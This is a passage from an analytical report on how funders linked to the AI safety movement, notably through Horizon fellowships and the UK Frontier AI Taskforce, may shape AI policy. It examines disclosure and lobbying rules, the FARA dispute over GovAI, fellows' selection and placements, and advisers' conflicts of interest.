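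Many Senate offices have not filed the forms for their fellows. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compared Senate records with lists of past fellows. Of 230 Senate placements in the AAAS directory between 2008 and 2018, only 42% had at least one of the two required forms on file, and 30% had both. For the American Political Science Association, the figures were 37% and 26%. About 14% of the reports filed from April 2016 to July 2018 did not name the source of the fellow's pay. The forms were kept on paper, and members of the public had to visit an office to see them.

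These figures predate the first AI fellows from Horizon, and compliance may have improved since. But they show that the existence of a disclosure rule is poor evidence that the public could learn who was paying a fellow. Congress was also careless with fellows from old, uncontroversial programmes, so a missing form for an AI fellow would not by itself suggest an attempt to hide something.

### Lobbyists, charities and unpaid advisers

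Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation that lobbies for itself must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and employs a lobbyist. A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that employer on lobbying over three months. The organisation's quarterly reports list its lobbyists, the issues and bills they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they approached and the total spent, but not the individual officials or the advice itself. Testimony and published articles do not count as lobbying contacts, and a scholar who spends a tenth of the week briefing congressional staff falls below the time threshold.

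This law counts anyone who functions as a member's employee, such as a fellow, as a covered official, so a lobbyist who calls a fellow about a bill makes a lobbying contact. When the fellow then advises the senator, that is ordinarily office work and nobody reports it as lobbying.

Tax law sets separate limits on lobbying by charities. Most can choose a formula that lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share after that, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $1 million could spend $175,000 (0.20 × 500,000 + 0.15 × 500,000). Lobbying here means giving legislators, their staff or the public a view on specific legislation, so balanced research and advice on agency regulations usually fall outside the limit. Private foundations, typically funded by one family or company, pay a 20% tax on anything they spend on lobbying. A foundation can still give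 general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. Charities must publish their tax returns but may remove their donors' names.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the only one of these American laws that deals directly with rival views. It requires agencies to keep the membership of their outside advisory committees fairly balanced and to open most meetings to the public. Committee members who serve as individual experts usually report their finances to the agency, which keeps the reports confidential. The Act does not apply when an official consults a single expert by telephone.

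It also does not apply to Congress, where the ban on private support limits informal advisers instead. In the 1990s a House investigation found that an outside organisation's employee had served as an unofficial policy adviser to Representative Newt Gingrich, with unusual access to his schedule. The investigators brought no charge, but they warned members not to let outsiders replace or supplement official staff, as the House Ethics Committee recounts.

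The table summarises the American rules.

| Role | Must disclose | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow in Congress | Senate: payer and pay, in a public report that the senator files. House: no public report | Draft bills and brief members under the office's direction, but not on work that benefits the sponsor (House) or relates to its interests (Senate) |
| Registered lobbyist | Client or employer, issues and bills, chambers and agencies contacted, money received or spent, certain political donations | Argue for a client's position and supply draft legislation |
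| Think-tank scholar | Usually nothing. House witnesses disclose certain government contracts and foreign government payments | Publish, testify, brief officials and suggest legislation, within the employer's tax limits on lobbying |
| Unpaid adviser | On a federal committee: usually a confidential financial report. Informal adviser in Congress: usually nothing | Advise an agency, but not on matters that affect the adviser's own finances without a waiver. In Congress, offer ideas but not do regular staff work |

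Scholars have the most freedom and the least to disclose. A sponsor who wanted to influence a bill quietly would therefore do better to pay for a scholar's briefings than to place a fellow in a Senate office, because a public form should name whoever pays the fellow.

### British rules

Codes of conduct govern British advisers more than statutes do. Under the Government Office for Science's code of practice for scientific advisory committees, members should declare interests that could affect their advice, or appear to affect it. Committees publish a register of these interests, and a member with a conflict may have to sit out a discussion. Experts who join a department as civil servants must declare their conflicts to it, though these declarations are not usually public. These arrangements suit standing committees, but when a minister informally asks a trusted researcher for an opinion,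 there is no committee and no register.

Members of Parliament must register substantial outside support for their work, including staff paid by someone else. This makes Westminster more open about such support than the House of Representatives.

The lobbying register is very narrow because the Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 requires only consultant lobbyists to sign up. These are people whose business contacts ministers or permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, on behalf of paying clients. Staff who lobby for their own employer are exempt, whether that is an AI company or a charity that wants to restrain one. So are consultants who speak only to a minister's political advisers or to less senior officials. Departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words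 on the subject. An AI nonprofit that briefed a minister should appear in that list but not in the lobbying register, and if it briefed the minister's political adviser it might appear in neither.

### Senator Cruz and the foreign-agent law

Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department and disclose the work, unless an exemption applies. According to Saul Ewing's *2025 FARA Report* (2026), the law is meant to let the government and the public judge the activities of people who might otherwise act secretly for a foreign backer.

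In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit research institute, of breaking this law. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that GovAI was a foreign organisation because its leaders lived in Britain and its American branch was a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. He said it had tried to influence American policy by commenting on proposed AI policies, speaking at a Senate forum, lobbying in Washington and co-hosting a San Francisco conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He also argued that GovAI could not use the exemption for academic work, because the Justice Department had advised in 2023 that the exemption does not cover anyone who engages in political activity. Cruz asked the department to provide any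 registration records and its communications with GovAI by 12 December.

The claim about political activity is the strongest, since the Act's definition covers almost any attempt to change government policy. The letter is much less clear about who was acting for whom. A foreign agent must act at a foreign principal's order, request or direction, or work with its money. Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" but argued that GovAI itself should register. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), took him to mean that foreign leaders controlled the American branch. That argument could succeed, because a foreign nonprofit can be a principal under the Act. The letter offers little support for the more serious suggestion that GovAI worked for the British government. A joint conference and research collaborations show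 that the two had contact, but they don't show that GovAI took orders from the government. Cruz also said GovAI seemed focused on left-wing social policy, partly because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

GovAI told FedScoop (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*) that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment, and there is no known public finding that GovAI had to register.

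Criminal cases under the Act became less likely in February 2025, when the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Mondaq's *AG Bondi Issues Important FARA Directive* concludes that this appears to limit prosecutions over policy advocacy for foreign nonprofits, although the department can still go to court to make an organisation register. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes the department's continued efforts to narrow key exemptions, which may have widened the duty to register.

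Other senators have since tried the same approach against different targets. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the department to investigate what he called a Chinese-led campaign against American data centres (Cotton 2026). He complained in passing about a panel on "the existential threat of AI" hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, and said two of its four speakers were Chinese government affiliates. Registration is a reasonable demand when a foreign government directs advocacy, but senators who demand it whenever a foreigner disagrees with them could frighten off foreign researchers whom Congress would benefit from hearing.

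### Proposed remedies

David Skaggs, a former congressman who suspected that Horizon masked its backers, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". The Senate form asks for the sponsoring organisation, which may not be the original source of the money. POGO found fellows from one institute who correctly named it on their forms but did not name the companies that sponsored its fellowships, including Coca-Cola and Wells Fargo. Some fellows placed through AAAS wrote "AAAS" when a partner society was paying them.

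The Senate could fix this by adding a question about each programme's largest donors and putting the forms online. The House would first have to adopt a form. Six groups asked it to do so in POGO's *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members, but the 2022 manual still does not require one. The cost would be small, and POGO already posts a similar report for each of its congressional fellows.

Privacy is the more serious objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names, because it burdened freedom of association. A rule only for organisations that place staff in Congress would be far narrower and might survive. It would also force a programme to refuse money from a donor-advised fund if the donor insisted on anonymity, which is much of the rule's purpose.

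A case from POGO's investigation shows why Tim Stretton wanted to keep fellows from working on their funders' issues. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee on a large energy bill. The society had lobbied on a nuclear proposal that the Senate added to the bill, and it publicly endorsed the bill. POGO thought the arrangement appeared to break Senate rules but did not allege deliberate manipulation. The society replied that it kept its fellows at arm's length and obeyed the ethics laws.

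Applied strictly, Stretton's rule would defeat the purpose of most specialist fellowships. An energy committee has little use for a nuclear engineer who may not work on nuclear power, and the same goes for an AI fellow who may not work on AI because the fellow's sponsor cares about it. A narrower rule could keep fellows off bills on which their funder has lobbied, or which would affect companies the funder has invested in. The office would then lose its expert on those bills, and someone would have to keep a reliable list of the funder's positions and investments. POGO uses a simpler safeguard with its own fellows, limiting its conversations with them to pay, personnel matters and administration.

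Pooled funding, which fits Saunders-Hastings's preference for unrestricted gifts, would stop donors from choosing the subject. House members may not raise or distribute money for fellows in their own offices, so an independent organisation would have to run the pool unless the House changed its rules. Public funding would remove donors altogether. At the old $105,000 stipend, a hundred fellows would cost $10.5 million a year, before benefits, training and administration. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, regards private fellowships as broadly positive but asks in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* why Congress does not hire such people itself. One reason is that voters often believe Congress already has too many staff, although House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to a Brookings Institution count cited by POGO.

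The most ambitious proposal is to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office in 1972 to study complex technologies, and it produced some 750 reports over 23 years. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Congress closed the office in the 1990s during Gingrich's drive for smaller government, although the 1970 Act's definition of a federal agency still includes it. The office then cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, estimates that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million.

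Congress has already rebuilt some of its lost capacity to assess technology. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a technology assessment team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Expanding it would probably be quicker than founding a new office.

A restored office would do more to encourage openness to rival views than any rule about fellows, because both parties would oversee its work and senators could use it to check a fellow's claims. Its full studies would often arrive too late for a staffer preparing for a vote that week. But the old office also gave quick answers, and Germany's equivalent published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. The new office would also have to compete for the same small pool of AI experts,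 some of whom would have received grants from the network.

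## Funded fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Reporters investigating the AI safety network's presence in Washington have focused on the Horizon fellowship. Horizon recruits and pays the fellows, and their host offices assign their work. The dispute is mostly about whether the funders influence that work.

### From application to government job

Candidates for the 2027 class had until 30 August 2026 to apply. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for applications. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. They need some expertise in AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology, which can come from self-study, but no policy experience. They apply to work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. Junior fellows,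 who usually have less than three years' work experience, can go only to think tanks.

Successful candidates train part-time from January to March, mostly online. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington where they meet dozens of technology policy specialists. In the programme's early years, congressional fellows trained separately, spending three full-time weeks in Washington with a partner organisation that Open Philanthropy's programme page did not name. Horizon's fellows still mix with those of TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress (2026) published a photograph of both groups at a launch event on Capitol Hill in January.

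Fellows look for a host in April and May. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers, and Horizon says that nearly everyone finds a place. The placement usually starts in the summer and lasts a year, or six months for junior fellows, and may be renewed for a second term. Some fellows work for two kinds of host. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a graduate who was to start at a security think tank and then move to the executive branch.

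Horizon pays a standard base salary of $130,000 to fellows, $78,000 to junior fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, a grade it added for the 2027 class. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits. The standard salary was $105,000 in 2023, when Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that higher pay could attract people who would later refuse a government salary. Senior fellows typically have at least 12 years' experience, and Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers, so they could have much more influence than a junior researcher. In a Senate office they would have to disclose their personal finances, because their salary, unlike the standard one, is above the Senate's threshold.

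According to Horizon, the host fully supervises and directs the fellow during the placement. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon occasionally catches up with fellows to offer career guidance and help them find permanent jobs. Those jobs were a main purpose from the start. In *AMA*, a 2021 question session on effective altruism's online forum, the organisers wrote that much of the value of such programmes came from "boosting fellows into career paths" that included time in government.

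Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have taken full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, put the share who stayed in policy and public service at 100% in an earlier evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. All the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But people who apply for such a fellowship probably want a government career already, and Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. A job in "policy" may also be at a think tank that shares a donor with Horizon.

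### Who pays and where fellows work

The fellowship began in 2021 as a project of Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot had helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy also funded, but he had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive grants. So he and his colleagues worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy for the first round.

The January 2022 grant of $2,869,940 paid for a class of 15, or about $191,000 per fellow. According to Open Philanthropy's grant record, the money went to individual fellows and some of their hosts, and also covered other programme costs, though the Washington Examiner has called it Horizon's seed funding. Open Philanthropy had said on its first programme page that it would pay some fellows directly through scholarships and others through a think tank or partner, depending on the host. Some first-year fellows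 therefore had no intermediary between them and the funder.

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the grant would have lasted more than four years at that rate. In November 2023 Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the launch grants had given Horizon some time but that it needed many sources of money. The magazine named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

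A month earlier, Zwetsloot had not answered when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. The share can be only partly worked out from later tax filings. Of the $30.1 million that Grantable counts for 2022 to 2024, Good Ventures gave 39%. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which host donor-advised funds, gave 47% between them, and eight other funders gave 14%. Moskovitz and Tuna therefore gave at least 39%. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors span the ideological spectrum, but this cannot be confirmed from the filings because they list nearly half the money under intermediaries.

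Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the first group, with ten at think tanks, three at federal agencies and two in the Senate. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. One of the Senate fellows, Max Katz, had a doctorate in physics and came from the chipmaker Nvidia to work for Senator Martin Heinrich on technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus. The other joined the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. One of the agency fellows helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot later cited this work as a highlight of the first year.

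The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship programme has grown quickly. *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a Horizon job advert with a February 2026 deadline, gives a total of more than 80 full-time placements since 2022. By July 2026 Horizon advertised a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. According to Rutgers, hosts have included the White House, the Department of War, the Department of Commerce, Senate committees and the personal offices of House members. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted 15 fellows in congressional offices. If that count is complete, fewer than one in five placements have been in Congress, although critics discuss the congressional placements far more than the others.

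### Politico's findings and the replies

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's October 2023 investigation, reported that the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had just proposed licences for companies that work on advanced AI, also had one, as did two important committees. Politico asked each office about its fellow. The table combines the offices' answers with details of the fellows' work from the article and Open Philanthropy's list of fellows.

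| Host | Fellow's known work | Host's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich | Technology, energy and the AI Caucus from 2022; a fellow attended the closed AI forum in September 2023 | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds | AI; attended the same forum | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement" in AI policy and mostly helps with Young's seat on a biotechnology commission |
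| Senator Blumenthal | AI, straight after a job at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing; the senator makes independent decisions |
| House Science Committee | AI | Policy staff direct the fellow's work on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI; the committee later hired the fellow | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research |

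All these offices had a reason to play down outside influence. Still, Young and the Commerce Committee named particular subjects in their answers, so anyone with access to the fellows' work could check those answers. A general assurance that the senator is in charge is harder to test, because a senator can make every final decision and still rely on the fellow's account of the options.

Politico wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". Its evidence was the photographs from the closed forum, which show that two fellows attended, and an Open Philanthropy job description that listed drafting legislation among a congressional fellow's likely tasks. Open Philanthropy published that description before most of these placements began. AI fellows in offices that were writing AI bills very likely did some work on them, but neither source identifies a passage that a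 fellow wrote.

Blumenthal's fellow is the most awkward case. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, and someone who had just left the company was working on AI for a senator who proposed it. Blumenthal might have been persuaded by his own hearings or by Josh Hawley, his Republican partner on the proposal, and the fellow might have opposed it. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them because of what they saw there. Any financial stake the fellow still had in OpenAI would matter more than the old job. The Senate probably would not have required the fellow to disclose it, since a standard fellow's pay was below the disclosure threshold.

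Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, but neither company chose or paid the fellows, so the accusation goes further than the evidence. Stretton's narrower argument, that fellows should avoid subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, does not depend on any link to a company.

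Horizon and Open Philanthropy answered that they were separate. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even while Horizon's founders were working as its consultants. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently.

The early documents fit Levine's account only if "active role" is read narrowly. *AMA* identifies Luke Muehlhauser, who was on Anthropic's board by 2023, as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the fellowship. Muehlhauser may never have interviewed a candidate, but according to the programme page, a second term required the agreement of Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host. Horizon has since taken over the programme and pays the fellows itself.

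### Did the programme choose people who agreed with its funder?

Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also praised ideological diversity and said that candidates were not expected "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 this language was gone from Horizon's page about the fellowship. Spokespeople for both organisations denied that they screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

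The programme's own recruitment posts are stronger evidence than the document Politico found. In 2021, the organisers asked for alignment with the funder's longtermist interests and wrote in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* that they aimed to enlarge the community of people working where American policy met Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". Open Philanthropy told applicants that year that its selection differed from that of TechCongress and the AAAS science fellowships because it was "particularly excited" about fellows who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

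The wording became milder the following year. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) looked for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". An applicant could share those priorities without believing AI was likely to cause extinction, and might even want to study the risk because they found the usual arguments for it weak. But an applicant who thought the whole subject distracted from discrimination and fraud would have found it hard to claim alignment honestly.

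These criteria applied to the fellows Politico was writing about. Those in Senate offices in October 2023 would have applied in 2021 or 2022, and the criteria in both rounds included alignment. The denials may accurately describe what Horizon did once it was independent, or may mean that nobody asked candidates for their views on extinction, but they are not a good description of how the first two classes were recruited.

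The first class of fellows had more varied backgrounds than the criteria would suggest. Three of the 15 had worked at research groups devoted to existential or long-term risk. Another had organised for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that held the September 2023 briefing on AI and civil rights, and one had been a consumer protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. Past employers are only a rough guide to beliefs, and a civil rights organiser may also worry about extinction, but a programme that wanted only committed longtermists could have chosen a more uniform group.

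The call for 2027 says that Horizon values attitude, abilities and knowledge more than formal credentials, and that it wants people who will work on the hardest problems in technology policy. It does not ask applicants to agree with a donor. Where Horizon advertises can still affect who applies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service posted its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025) on an effective altruism website, but the call also appeared on a general jobs board, and university careers offices circulated the 2027 call. The number of applicants and fellows from each channel would show whether the wider advertising made a difference.

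### Fellows and export controls

Two years after Politico's investigation, the Washington Examiner looked at a different policy, the US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Many effective altruists support the restrictions because they fear that China would use the chips for military AI without adequate safeguards. The newspaper found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and that some fellows had worked on the restrictions.

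The evidence came from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, and studied whether they could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to stay in government.

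The work of both fellows is well documented, but their hosts would have given similar work to almost anyone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls, and the bureau exists largely to enforce them. Many national security conservatives also want tight restrictions on China, for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The data scientist's project looks more like a result of the funder's influence, because it combined AI and biosecurity, Open Philanthropy's two priorities for the fellowship. But the bureau may have set the topic, or the fellow may already have been interested in it.

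Senator Jim Banks's office is the Examiner's main congressional example. While it hosted a Horizon fellow, his office worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. Because the letters are closer in time to the fellowship than Banks's later GAIN AI Act, they are a better place to look for the fellow's work, but the Examiner did not report who drafted them.

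The split between the parties counts against the idea that Horizon serves one of them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a funder is steering AI policy, since a funder who wanted stricter rules for AI companies or chip exports would need votes from both parties. The Examiner also found essays in which fellows attacked apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposed overly burdensome regulation, so at least some fellows could disagree publicly with the movement. It relied for the other fellows' views on an unnamed source close to Horizon, who knew fellows socially and thought they held a wide range of views.

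Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that hosts alone decide what fellows do. The first claim is plausible because Horizon depends on offices of both parties to accept its fellows. Horizon could still affect policy, because it and its donors decide that the extra staff will specialise in AI and biotechnology.

### How a funder could affect an office

The investigations document who paid the fellows, where many of them worked and some of what they did. The claim that the fellows pushed government towards the funder's priorities is an inference. It could be true in several ways, some better supported than others.

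The claim that sponsors directly instruct fellows has the least support. Neither investigation produced a message in which Horizon or a donor told a fellow what to write or recommend. A sponsor who tried this would risk losing access to every office if one fellow complained.

Guidance on where to work is more likely to have had an effect. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. But fellows in the original programme were promised help identifying "promising potential host organizations and offices" and introductions to hiring managers. A recommendation from someone who knows Washington could matter a great deal to a physicist who has never worked there. Horizon's advice might therefore explain why all of Schumer's main partners on AI had fellows. But this might equally have happened without any advice, since ambitious AI specialists would want to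 work for the senators who were writing AI rules, and those senators most needed help.

Fellows can also affect an office by knowing more than anyone else there. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. A fellow in such an office might choose which problem to work on and which experts to consult, as well as draft the memo. Where the senator already has a firm position, the same fellow would mostly fill in details. Victoria Houed, a former TechCongress fellow, told Roll Call that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority count for more in Congress than good ideas.

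When an office hires its fellow permanently, the government pays the salary, and the fellow no longer needs Horizon's money or its consent to a second term. The Examiner argues that Horizon's influence persists after such a hire, and it may be right if Horizon selected the person for their outlook. A former fellow who hopes to return to a think tank funded by Horizon's donor has more reason to care what that donor thinks.

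Horizon also offers a quicker route into federal agencies, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who have already worked in government or policy, according to a call for applications that Binghamton University reprinted. The deadline for the 2026 round was 22 July, some weeks before several US officials attacked effective altruism by name. If those attacks make agencies reluctant to take Horizon's fellows, Horizon should place fewer of them in the executive branch in 2027.

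Zwetsloot does not see fellowships as a long-term solution to the government's shortage of experts, and he told Politico he hoped they would one day be unnecessary. The rate at which offices replace fellows with permanent experts is therefore a fair test of the programme. Horizon's figure for alumni in policy jobs does not measure that rate, because it includes former fellows at think tanks, who do not work for the government.

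### Evidence that would settle the question

Records of fellows' tasks would be the most direct evidence of influence. For each AI bill or letter, an office could keep dated drafts and record who assigned the work and which outside groups supplied text. If a fellow added a provision that the senator had never discussed and that closely followed a funder's published proposal, the case would be strong. If the senator's instructions already contained the provision, the fellow would look more like ordinary staff. Journalists have a better chance of getting such records from agencies than from congressional offices, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

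A survey could show whether Horizon chooses fellows who already hold certain views about AI or changes their views after choosing them. Researchers would ask all finalists how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which AI problems the government should tackle first. They would ask both accepted and rejected finalists again after the training, after the placement and two years later. If the accepted candidates were more worried than the rejected ones from the start, Horizon would be selecting for that view, deliberately or not. If the two groups started with similar views and diverged during the training, the programme would be the likelier cause. The answers would have to be confidential, or applicants might say what they thought Horizon wanted to hear.

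Neither method shows what an office would have done without a fellow. To estimate that, researchers could compare offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one. Such offices exist. Open Philanthropy noted that about 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and that TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020. Most Horizon fellows also turn down at least one offer. Researchers could count AI bills, letters and hearing questions from both groups before and after the placements.

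The two groups would still differ, because fellows probably prefer offices with more power over AI. Comparing how much each office changed would reduce this problem. Horizon could reduce it further by asking fellows to name two offices they liked equally and flipping a coin to choose between them.

The small number of fellows would still make any effect hard to detect. Suppose that one in five comparable offices introduces an AI bill each year. Among 15 offices with fellows, an average of three would introduce one if fellows made no difference, and six if fellows doubled the rate. But even if fellows made no difference, six or more offices would introduce a bill by chance about 6% of the time. If fellows did double the rate, there would still be about a 40% chance that fewer than six offices would introduce one. A convincing study would therefore need to pool several years of fellows and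 include those from TechCongress and AAAS. Because those programs have different funders, including them would also help show whether any effect came from Horizon in particular or from having any AI expert in the office.

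## Advisory posts in the British and American governments

Outside experts appointed to government posts can have more power than fellows, because they may help decide which dangers a government studies and which organisations it consults. People close to the AI safety network gained an unusually large official role in Britain in 2023, when the government set up a taskforce on the most capable AI models.

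### How Britain built its taskforce

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT. In June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and founder of the venture fund Plural, as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and had delegated authority to make decisions quickly, as the head of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic. The announcement lists his qualifications but mentions no rival candidates or competition for the post.

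That September the taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and announced an advisory board. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) listed seven members. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, joined to speak about the use of AI in everyday medicine. The other three were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI; Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI; and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping Sunak prepare an international AI Safety Summit for November. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, advised the taskforce while it planned its research. The taskforce wrote that it had set up the board itself but did not explain how it chose the members.

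When Hogarth arrived in June, the department that housed the taskforce employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of Krueger's doctoral students, who had joined in April. Eleven weeks later the taskforce's team had a combined total of over 50 years of such experience. Some came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

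### The advisers' reported ties

Shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a campaigning journalism nonprofit, called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times published a version of the nonprofit's investigation as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, and Politico Europe had examined several of the same people in September. These accounts often don't distinguish ties to the AI safety network from ties to technology companies, so the table lists them separately.

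| Adviser | Ties to the network | Ties to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth, chair | Wrote a widely read Financial Times essay in April 2023 on the danger of "God-like AI"; effective altruists welcomed his appointment | Had shares in Anthropic, Stability AI and other AI companies |
| Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the board | Urged people at an effective altruism conference to consider joining the government | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, whose investors include two founders of DeepMind |
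| Yoshua Bengio, board member | His institute, Mila, received a $2.4 million project grant from Open Philanthropy, which Krueger helped to obtain | Google gave Mila $10 million in three grants from 2016; ServiceNow bought an AI company he had co-founded |
| Paul Christiano, board member | Once advised Open Philanthropy; his research centre received $1.5 million from it and more from similar funders | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
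| David Krueger, research consultant | Received about $2.3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders | None reported |

Christiano had the most direct conflict of interest. He was advising the taskforce, and one of its first partners was ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, which he had co-founded. The taskforce's choice was reasonable, since ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities and few other groups had done so. But Christiano should have stayed out of any decision about the partnership. The Citizens also reported that when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky.

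Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million. This is misleading, because research grants generally pay for students, staff and computing. Such grants still give a researcher a reason to stay on good terms with the funder.

The evidence against Bengio and Clifford mostly concerns their ties to companies. Google's money went to a large institute, and in March 2023 Bengio had signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory, including Google's, to pause work on its most powerful systems. The DeepMind founders had invested in Clifford's company, which gave him a reason to value their goodwill just as the taskforce was preparing to test DeepMind's models. A government spokesperson told Politico Europe that Clifford was not part of the core effective altruism movement.

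The taskforce's list of partner organisations is better evidence that it drew on a narrow circle than any one adviser's history. Politico Europe found that donors linked to effective altruism funded three of the four main partners, all except the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. The taskforce also planned to work with Jeff Alstott and colleagues at RAND, a few months after Open Philanthropy made grants to RAND.

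### The government's answers on conflicts of interest

The government answered in detail for Hogarth and in general terms for everybody else. His terms appear in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register updated in February 2025. He sold his shares in Anthropic, two other companies within the taskforce's scope, and one outside it. The sales used June 2023 prices, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He also arranged to receive no personal gain from his stake in Stability AI.

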